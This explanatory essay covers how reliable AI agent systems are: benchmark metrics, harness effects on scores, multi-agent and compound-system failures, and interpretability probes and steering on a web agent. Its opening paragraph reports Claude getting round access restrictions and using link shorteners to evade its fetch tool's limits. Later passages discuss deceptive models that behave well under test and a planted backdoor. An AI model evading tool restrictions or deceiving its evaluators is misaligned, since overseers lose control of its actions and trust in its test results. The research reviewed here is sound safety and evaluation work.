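People still find most natural flaws by watching what models do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. One could examine the model's activations to find out why it tried the link shorteners, but would have to examine the tool to find out why the attempt worked.

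## Failures and reliability measurements in assembled systems

A single incident, such as Claude's use of link shorteners, doesn't show how often a whole system fails or which parts are usually responsible. To find out, researchers run systems many times and check the results, or collect reports of failures from systems already in use.

### Twelve metrics and fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues divided their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics:

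| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether the runs use a similar mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in a similar order |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay steady |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change |
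| | Prompts | Accuracy when someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80 per cent confidence means 80 per cent success |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a violation |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are |

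Outcome consistency can differ between systems with the same accuracy. Suppose two refund assistants each get 60 per cent of requests right. One always succeeds on the same six requests out of ten, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every request, so it scores $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. The shop could find out which kinds of request the first assistant gets wrong and send those to a person, but it can't tell in advance which customers will get a wrong answer from the second.

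The Brier score compares the agent's confidence with the result of each task:

$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \frac{(c_1 - y_1)^2 + (c_2 - y_2)^2 + \dots + (c_T - y_T)^2}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $c_i$ is the confidence that the agent reports after task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. In this invented example, two assistants each handle ten requests and get seven right:

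| Assistant | Confidence on the 7 successes | Confidence on the 3 failures | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| B | 95% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.97 |

For assistant A, the squared gap is 0.09 on each success and 0.49 on each failure. The average is 0.21, so the score is 0.79. A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help find the three mistakes. B is less well calibrated, but the shop could catch all three by having a person check every request where B's confidence is below 50 per cent.

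Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26.

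They ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, runs can differ because rounding errors vary with the server's load. To test robustness, they also paraphrased each task's instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The study's results page for GPT-5.5, Princeton University's *Agent*, reports accuracies of 62.8 and 79.5 per cent on the two benchmarks and overall reliability scores of 0.79 and 0.89. The overall score averages measures that can differ widely. On the benchmark with the lower accuracy, GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 for robustness but only 0.61 for consistency.

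Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but carried them out in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Five runs per task give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2. This is because, by luck, some tasks would get mostly successes and others mostly failures.

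Surprisingly, most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. The losses were larger on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and move further from the answer with each step.

Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which cases to hand to a person, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Newer models also broke fewer rules, though another language model judged this.

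How small the improvement in reliability looks depends partly on how one calculates the average. Fault robustness had little room to rise because it was already close to its maximum, and Rabanser and colleagues say that real deployments involve disruptions their tests didn't cover. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy. The study shows that reliability lagged behind accuracy over two years on two benchmarks. Its newest models are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, on which the choice of scaffold had a large effect.

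### One set of weights, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested Astra with two scaffolds, which testers usually call harnesses, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

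The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
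| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 points at every setting. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, costing about $17,000 at maximum effort compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness.

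OpenAI had investigated a similar gap two months earlier, using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it sells both the model and the service with these settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same conclusion.

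ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, so neither gives the "true" score. Mixing the two causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

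A less extreme case comes from Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents. On CORE-Bench, another of HAL's benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with the one the team had used before, although the team also corrected some grading errors.

Astra's weights were the same with both harnesses. Someone who understood every circuit in them would still need to know what text and saved reasoning the harness supplies to predict whether Astra would score 55 or 99.9 per cent. For the same reason, the shop can't rely on a published score for the model in its refund assistant. It has to test the model with its own loop, policy documents and payment tool.

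### Agents that work in teams

Some systems divide a task among several agents that have their own instructions and send one another messages. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven such systems for programming, maths and general tasks. Six experts read 150 records of runs, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and looked for recurring problems without a preset list. They identified 14 kinds of failure.

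Three annotators refined the definitions until they agreed closely on a sample of runs, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team then had a language model label a larger set of 1,642 runs. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not recognising that the task is finished, ignoring its requirements |
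| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against their own stated reasoning, drifting off the task |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly, incompletely or not at all |

In one run, an agent in charge of a phone's functions didn't send its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't request it, and the logins kept failing. In another, a team of agents wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review, but nobody had checked it against the rules of chess.

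The systems failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of tasks, but most of them used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these rates are out of date. The experiments on redesigning a system are more useful. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive. The researchers kept the same underlying model and changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, which improved task success by 9.4 per cent. Adding a check of the program against its overall purpose, again with the same model, improved task success by 15.6 per cent.

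Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come more from how the agents are organised than from the limits of any one model. Their evidence only partly supports this. They deliberately looked for failures that better design could reduce, so they were bound to find many design failures, and success rates remained low after the design changes.

Their labels also describe what happened in a run, which isn't always why it failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to agents that investigate technical problems. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of a thorough search.

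### Failures that pass every health check

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incident reports from working systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They sorted the incidents into 23 kinds of failure in five categories:

| Category | Share of incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25.3% | A search index goes out of date |
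| Generation | 20.7% | A model invents an answer from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 19.3% | One slow tool holds up everything else |
| Orchestration | 18.7% | The control code retries forever |
| Integration | 16.0% | Two components encode text differently |

Silent degradation, in which a system passes its health checks but produces wrong output, was involved in 51 per cent of the incidents. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true average for silent failures is probably longer, since those that nobody noticed were not reported.

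One system answered questions using documents from a search index. Its retriever found documents close to a question by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. When engineers rebuilt the index, the new embeddings were scaled differently. This shifted the similarity scores slightly, and 40 per cent of the top documents were now irrelevant. The model still wrote fluent, confident answers from the documents it received, but their F1 score, which combines how much of an answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for eleven days, because every component was running at its normal speed.

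In a second incident, an automatic job rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, but the system kept using the old one for users' questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system answered from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

Paul and Nandy also tested ways to limit the damage. They built a system with six components, introduced faults, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Quality checks between components caught 73 per cent of silent failures. One check blocked retrieved documents if their average similarity to the question was below 0.62, a threshold that would have caught the fall to 0.41. Systems with three or more safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, and those with only basic monitoring in 28.7 minutes.

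These percentages are rough indications at best. The company incidents came from only a few organisations, and the open-source ones mostly involved two popular frameworks. All the experiments used the same small system, which was not in real use. The comparison of recovery times was also weak, because Paul and Nandy didn't test their safeguards against retrying failed requests after increasing delays, which many engineering teams already do.

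The shares also don't show how often systems fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that calculating a rate requires dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. Collections of incident reports rarely include such a measure. Retrieval might lead the table because retrievers fail often, or because more of the reports came from systems that use them.

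### Locating the cause of a failure

A failure can be caused by the model's weights, by the inputs the system gave the model, or by something outside the model altogether. The category names in these studies don't identify the cause. For example, Cemri and colleagues think an agent may ignore a requirement because of a poorly designed workflow, an unclear user request, or a limitation of the language model.

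An engineer with a complete record of a run can often find out by experiment:

1. Check whether the model's output was right, given what it received. If it was, and the result was still wrong, the cause is outside the model.
2. If the output was wrong, correct the inputs and run the model again, several times. If it now succeeds, the cause is in the inputs.
3. If it still fails, the cause is in the weights.

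This is similar to activation patching, but the engineer replaces text instead of activations. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a tool that looks for the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Its developers trained it on runs they had labeled using replays of this kind and faults they had introduced deliberately.

Some of the failures above fit this scheme easily, and for each one we can ask what a researcher with the model's weights and activations could learn:

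| Failure | Where the cause lies | What internal evidence could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" | Weights | Where the two requests lead to different computations |
| The model is equally confident when right and wrong | Weights | Possibly a better warning sign than its stated confidence |
| The index returns irrelevant documents | Inputs | That the answer depended on those documents |
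| The harness discards earlier reasoning | Inputs | Possibly that the model lacks a plan, but not why |
| A slow tool blocks other requests | Outside the model | Nothing |
| The loop pays a customer twice | Outside the model | Nothing |

Internal evidence is most promising for failures caused by the model's weights, particularly for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence because customers using a model through a company's interface normally can't see its internal representations. A developer could train a probe on the activations to predict which tasks the agent will fail. The study didn't test this, and the probe would be worth using only if it predicted failures on new tasks better than the agent's own ratings.

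When a failure comes from the inputs, internal evidence can explain only how the model used them, as in the earlier case of last year's refund policy. In the two index incidents, the most useful warning sign was the similarity score, which comes from the retriever's embeddings. Engineers could monitor that score without knowing anything about the language model's circuits.

It isn't always clear which part of a system is at fault. In the index failure, a better model might have noticed that the retrieved documents were irrelevant and declined to answer, so changing either the index or the weights could have fixed the problem. In a team of agents, one agent's bad output becomes input to another, so an engineer has to work back to the first run that went wrong. In the username example, the supervisor lacked information because the phone agent hadn't supplied it.

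Pan and colleagues classify failures by whether they involve a technical component, the agent's loop of checks and actions, the agent's conduct, or the network of agents and the people who oversee it. They identify failures at all four levels in the 2026 cybersecurity evaluations in which agents reached real computer systems. Developers attributed those incidents partly to misconfigured test environments. The scheme helps assign safeguards, but it doesn't distinguish failures caused by a model's weights from those caused by its inputs.

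Sorting Paul and Nandy's incidents by location gives a rough idea of how much internal evidence could contribute. Tools, orchestration and integration account for 54 per cent of the incidents, and most of these probably had causes outside the model. Retrieval accounts for another quarter. The remaining 20.7 per cent are in the generation category, but many of those began with bad retrieval, so probably fewer than one in five incidents in this collection had its main cause in the language model's weights.

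The true proportion could easily be higher elsewhere, because engineers write incident reports when something breaks but may not write one when a model misjudges a single refund. The proportion also doesn't measure severity. A hidden tendency to write insecure code, like the one researchers planted in the model with the 2024 trigger, could matter more than many slow tools.

### What system tests miss

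A system test can reveal a failure wherever its cause lies, provided that the failure happens during the test and someone recognises it. Rare failures often don't happen during a test. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 airline tasks five times, making 130 ordinary runs per model. A fault that occurred at random in one run in a thousand would have only a 12 per cent chance of appearing at least once in those runs.

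*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows roughly how many runs it takes to find the rarer kinds of failure. The researchers identified 26 specific kinds in 3,211 failed runs, then drew random samples of those runs to see how many kinds each sample would have revealed. Samples of 50 revealed 81 per cent of the kinds on average, and samples of 500 revealed 95 per cent. Even samples of 2,000 sometimes missed one. The rarest kinds included an agent misreading a tool's output, which could be expensive in a refund assistant. The samples contained only failed runs, so a tester whose system usually succeeds would need many more runs.

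The record of a run may not show that it failed. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that runs with wrong results often finish without any error message. The researchers asked several language models to judge what had gone wrong, and the models sometimes disagreed even when given the same inputs and definitions. Replaying a run with corrected inputs gives firmer evidence about the cause, but someone must first notice the failure and know the correct inputs.

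A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the document collection or the tools change, and that engineers should then retest the affected parts. In the index incidents, a test from the week before each rebuild would have given a misleadingly high score for the week after. A new harness can have as large an effect, as Astra's scores show.

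Even a list of possible failures may not apply to a new design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of the 14 kinds of failure listed by Cemri and colleagues, including loss of the conversation history, didn't arise because they require agents to share one process. Other kinds appeared that can happen only when agents have separate owners or private information. If the shop let its refund assistant negotiate directly with a supplier's agent, it would need new tests for failures that its old ones didn't cover.

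## Interpretability methods applied to a failing web agent

System tests can show that an agent failed, and a replay can often trace the failure to the model, but neither explains what went wrong in the model's computation. In November 2026, Aghzal and colleagues used standard interpretability methods to try to explain why their web-browsing agent sometimes tries to use a button or search box that isn't on the page.

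### A search box that wasn't there

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, and worked on live websites. At each step, the scaffold gave the model the task, a simplified description of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. An instruction in capital letters prohibited any other output. In 300 episodes of at most ten steps each, the model produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6 per cent of them were not on the list.

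One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a site that sells used cars. The model wrote an action to type "Tesla Model 3" into a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list contained no such box. A valid first step would have been to click the "Shop" link at the top of the page. The mistake was in the action's "selector", the short piece of code that identifies which element of the page to act on.

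The researchers used the logit lens to decode the model's activations into likely next tokens at the point where it names the element. In failed cases, the last seven layers mostly favoured generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", whereas in valid cases they favoured words from the page. This fits the idea that the model settles on a sensible plan for a typical website without matching it to the actual page.

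An ordinary program can catch every one of these errors without interpretability by comparing the action with the list, and the loop could then run the model again. Because the errors are so easy to label, they are a convenient test of whether interpretability can explain them.

### Predicting and correcting the error

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict invalid actions from the residual stream, and tested them on episodes not in the training data. The best probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.80. This means it scores a random invalid action above a random valid one 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. It would make a fairly crude alarm. If the scores for valid and invalid actions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of the invalid actions also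 flags about 36 per cent of the valid ones.

They then used the probes for steering:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\hat{v}, \qquad \hat{v} = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one layer and position, $w$ is the probe weights, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The minus sign makes the direction point towards valid actions. The table compares steering at three positions with the best result from changing selected attention heads and MLP blocks. The last column is a calculation that assumes the same rates would hold for all 2,071 actions.

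| Change to the model | Invalid actions corrected | Valid actions broken | Invalid share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 33% |
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% | 26% |
| Steering at the start of the selector | 85.4% | 7.0% | 9% |
| Steering at the start of the element's name | 46.3% | 10.1% | 24% |
| Changing selected heads and MLP blocks | 8.9% | 2.4% | 31% |

Steering at the start of the selector works well, but about half of the remaining invalid actions would be new ones caused by the steering. Doubling the strength corrected no invalid actions and broke 97 per cent of valid ones. The 85.4 per cent correction rate is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. The published percentages fit a test set of about 41 invalid and 129 valid actions, so the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 93 per cent. A "corrected"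 action only has to appear on the list, so it could still be a useless click.

The researchers next changed the action list from JSON, a common data format, to a numbered list, keeping the tasks and selectors the same. The same steering direction then corrected only 58.1 per cent of invalid actions and still broke 7 per cent of valid ones. The direction therefore depends partly on the prompt's layout, although it kept about two-thirds of its effect. An engineer at the shop could similarly weaken a probe on the refund model by reformatting the order records, without changing the model's weights.

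A sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not help explain the failure. Aghzal and colleagues took one with 131,072 features, which others had trained on text, and looked for features that differed between invalid and valid actions. The top ten mostly promoted tokens with no obvious connection to the failure. The researchers suspect that an SAE trained on text lacks concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment. They may be right, but they tested one SAE at one layer. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports SAE features associated with failure and success in models that control robots. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, and these came from four different tasks. For another feature, 28 of the top 30 runs succeeded. These are among the most extreme features the researchers found, so someone should check them on new runs.

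### Four assumptions about agents

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues had argued in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier position paper, that the field's successes rest on assumptions that agents violate. Between them, the two papers discuss four:

- **Localised causes.** A few components and a few parts of the prompt produce the behaviour.
- **Comparable steps.** Researchers can find two runs that differ in one controlled respect.
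- **A single moment of decision.** The model's choice is located at one token position or step.
- **A closed system.** Researchers can ignore what happens outside the model.

The web agent provides strong evidence against the assumption that steps are comparable, weaker evidence about whether causes are localised and when the agent makes a decision, and almost no evidence about the closed system.

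### The search for responsible components

To find out which components matter, the researchers took valid actions and either multiplied one MLP block's output by ten or added random noise to one attention head. Most of these changes had little effect. Those that caused invalid actions produced errors unlike the natural ones, which are well-formed names for things that don't exist. Amplifying the MLP block at layer 15, for example, turned a valid selector into a string beginning "VAR-1000000000".

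They then changed components in groups. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved that of the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24, which gave the 8.9 per cent in the table. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across many components. The evidence is consistent with this, but multiplying a block's output by ten pushes the network far outside its normal range, so gibberish is unsurprising. Less extreme changes might have identified a smaller set of components.

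The cause was also hard to locate in the prompt. In cases where the model wrote "Search", adding noise to the action list reduced the probability of that word to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67. So the list matters, but this doesn't show which feature of some lists leads the model to invent a search box. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same element and could recover its name from the record of past actions when noise hid the list. A circuit that reads the list would therefore explain some valid actions but not others with the same output.

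The success of steering is consistent with all this, because many components can contribute to the single direction that steering changes at a single layer. Researchers who find that direction can change the behaviour without explaining how the model computes it.

### Why matched prompts failed

Activation patching needs matched prompts, but here the valid and invalid actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to construct pairs by taking a valid step, deleting the chosen action from the list and running the model again. Only 38 per cent of these changes produced an invalid action. In the rest, the model chose another valid one, as they explain on the position paper's project page.

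The paired original and altered runs also diverged by the next step, when they chose the same element only 28 per cent of the time. Their pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. Swapping activations between two such runs would change the page, the history and the decision all at once.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying a simpler decision, whether a model calls a tool or replies in ordinary text. In Qwen3-8B, a special marker at the start of the reply opens a tool call, so the model makes the whole decision in one token. Changing one verb in a coding request, such as "write" to "discuss", could switch the model from calling a tool to replying in text. The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts that differed in this way, keeping only pairs in which the switch happened.

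When the researchers copied the residual stream at layer 24 from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, at the last position of the prompt, the model called a tool on every held-out pair. They averaged the difference between the two kinds of run to get a single direction, then tested it on simulated customer-support conversations for a telecoms company, with 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context and at least 16 tools. Subtracting the direction suppressed 36.7 per cent of tool calls, and adding it caused a call on 70 per cent of turns that would otherwise have been text. A random direction of the same length had almost no effect. The researchers found similar directions in seven models.

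They also traced part of the model's tendency to call tools to the scaffold's text. With the full instructions, the model's average probability of calling a tool after a neutral request was 0.85. When the researchers deleted the template that shows the format of a tool call, the probability fell to almost zero. Explaining why a refund assistant calls its payment tool too readily might therefore require studying both the model's activations and the instructions the shop's engineers wrote.

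This is the best result so far for interpretability in agents, and it shows that controlled experiments are possible even with a long prompt. But the decision studied has only two outcomes, while the web agent can name any element. Gong and colleagues didn't test whether the model calls the right tool with the right arguments. They also had trouble finding a small circuit, because reproducing the behaviour accurately required many components.

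### Directions that change during a conversation

Even when two steps are similar enough to compare, a direction may not mean the same thing at both. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They summarised its performance on a set of questions $Q$ with a margin:

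$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q \in Q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer, $a^+$ is the true answer and $a^-$ is the false one. A question adds 5 to the margin if the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, and subtracts 5 if the scores are swapped.

The researchers then gave the model a prewritten conversation in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed positive, but the margin for questions about chakras became negative, so the probe rated the false answers as true. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78 per cent to zero. The researchers had already tried to separate truth from what the model was about to say by including in the probe's training data an "opposite day" game in which the model gives wrong answers on purpose.

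Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models may show it more strongly. Steering along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

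The experiments covered only a few conversations, several of them deliberately strange. Most customers asking about headphones won't try to convince a refund assistant that it is a god, but one might spend twenty messages insisting that it had promised her a refund. If the shop relies on a probe to detect false claims, it should test the probe late in such conversations as well as on first messages.

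### When the model makes its choice

Aghzal and colleagues interpret the AUC of 0.80 as evidence that the model has already committed to an invalid action before it starts writing. Another possible explanation is that some pages are harder than others. A page without a search box may lead to more invalid actions, and a probe could do well by recognising such pages. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a better test, which compares successful and failed runs of the same task.

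The steering results suggest that the model's choice is only partly fixed at the end of the prompt, since steering there corrected half as many errors as steering at the start of the selector. At the start of the selector, the probe's signal was strong even in the first layer, so it probably reflects words the model has already written, such as a sentence about searching for the car. A classifier that read only the text might do nearly as well as the probe.

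Other studies have found that the point at which failure becomes predictable varies. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B predicted eventual failure in TextCraft, a text game, with an AUC of 0.86 after one round. For a smaller Qwen model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the AUC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third.

A probe meant to stop a bad action can run after the model has written the whole tool call. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested probes at that point in 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. After they excluded the models that made the most errors, most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and those on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion. Many also detected kinds of error that were absent from their training data.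 Such a probe could help the refund assistant avoid errors that a format check can't catch, such as a refund of 400 pounds instead of 40. But the test used single requests with clearly defined tools, and the shop's conversations are messier. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 86.4 per cent accuracy in a similar task.

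The choice between tools may also be readable before the model writes anything. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages switched the model from one tool to the other in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. It never worked for near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message". The model was more likely to choose the wrong tool when a request was about equally close to two tools, and this signal predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78. Comparing the probabilities of the tools' full names predicted errors about as well without using activations, but took longer.

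### What happens outside the model

The position paper points out that the same computation can succeed one day and fail the next because a website has changed. The web-agent study can't test how much this matters, because it checks each action against a list made from the page at that moment. A click on a listed link counts as valid even if the site then fails to respond.

The choice of failure also limits the study. Each invented page element is visible in a single output, although the position paper classes such errors as trajectory-level failures, which develop over several steps, rather than surface-level failures, such as a missing bracket. The study doesn't include an agent that gradually drifts away from its goal or keeps trying a plan that has already failed. Such failures might be much harder to explain. The study also covers only one small model. The group's earlier behavioural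 work found that frontier models invent page elements too, but they may do so for different internal reasons.

Wu and colleagues tested whether reading a single choice correctly helps with a whole task. On 20 simulated airline tasks, they replaced each model's tool choices with the ones they had read from its activations. Depending on the model, the change ranged from six fewer completed tasks to one more (−30 to +5 percentage points). One possible reason is that their readings mostly reflect the topic of a request. When a customer wants to change a flight, the topic stays the same throughout the conversation, but the agent has to look up her booking before it can change it.

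## Arguments for and against combining internal and system-level evidence

Reading an agent's tool choices correctly didn't help it complete airline tasks, but internal evidence could still help people judge how reliable an agent is. Few people propose judging reliability from a model's activations alone. They mostly disagree about how much interpretability adds to tests of the model and the system around it, and whether that is worth the resources it takes.

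### Causes that tests don't trigger

The best-known case for looking inside models is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence when testers are looking for deceit, because a deceitful model would behave well when questioned. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer might reveal something but nobody would rely on it.

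Amodei applies the argument to other flaws. Developers discover jailbreaks only by trying prompts, and there are far too many to try them all. If they could see inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He adds that some businesses can't use AI because nobody can set limits on its mistakes, and that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable.

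Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" for models, a check-up that is very likely to find many kinds of problem. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That looked ambitious in the autumn of 2026, when the company's system cards still relied mainly on behavioural audits. Amodei acknowledges a gap between finding concepts in a model and making practical use of them. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so most had probably not been found. He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage in industries that need explanations.

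Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once held a similar view, but by 2025 he had come to think it was a double standard to judge testing strictly while overlooking equally deep problems with interpretability. The cause of a failure that testing hasn't triggered may well be somewhere in the weights, but researchers won't necessarily find it. A sufficiently capable model might even learn to compute things in ways that researchers can't decipher with their tools.

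Testers can also edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't in a test, or put the same question to many copies that can't coordinate their answers. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the best evidence for Amodei's argument, but even there the researchers knew what to look for because the model kept remarking on tests.

### Two checks with different blind spots

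Internal evidence can be useful even if it is unreliable, as long as it catches some of the flaws that tests miss. Nanda now holds a similar view. He doubts that either interpretability or outside testing will give high reliability for AI systems far more capable than people, but he thinks several imperfect checks are better than one. For example, a probe that needs little compute could run on every request and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he suggested that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps.

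Barez and colleagues also recommend interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In their account, researchers use odd behaviour to decide where to look inside the model, then run behavioural tests to check what they think they have found. If a probe signals deceptive reasoning, for instance, they can intervene on the activations to find out whether it is a false alarm. If it isn't, they need a more thorough analysis to explain why the model deceives.

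A second check adds less if it misses the same flaws as the first. In an invented example, 10 per cent of models like the shop's have a certain hidden flaw. A behavioural test catches 60 per cent of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. An internal check catches 50 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent.

Out of 10,000 such models, 1,000 have the flaw. The behavioural test passes 400 of these, along with 8,550 of the 9,000 sound models. The chance that a model with a clean test result has the flaw is therefore

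$$\frac{400}{400 + 8550} \approx 4.5\%$$

The next table shows what happens when a model must also pass the internal check.

| How the errors are related | Flawed models that pass both | Sound models that pass both | Chance of a flaw after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 200 | 7,695 | 2.5% |
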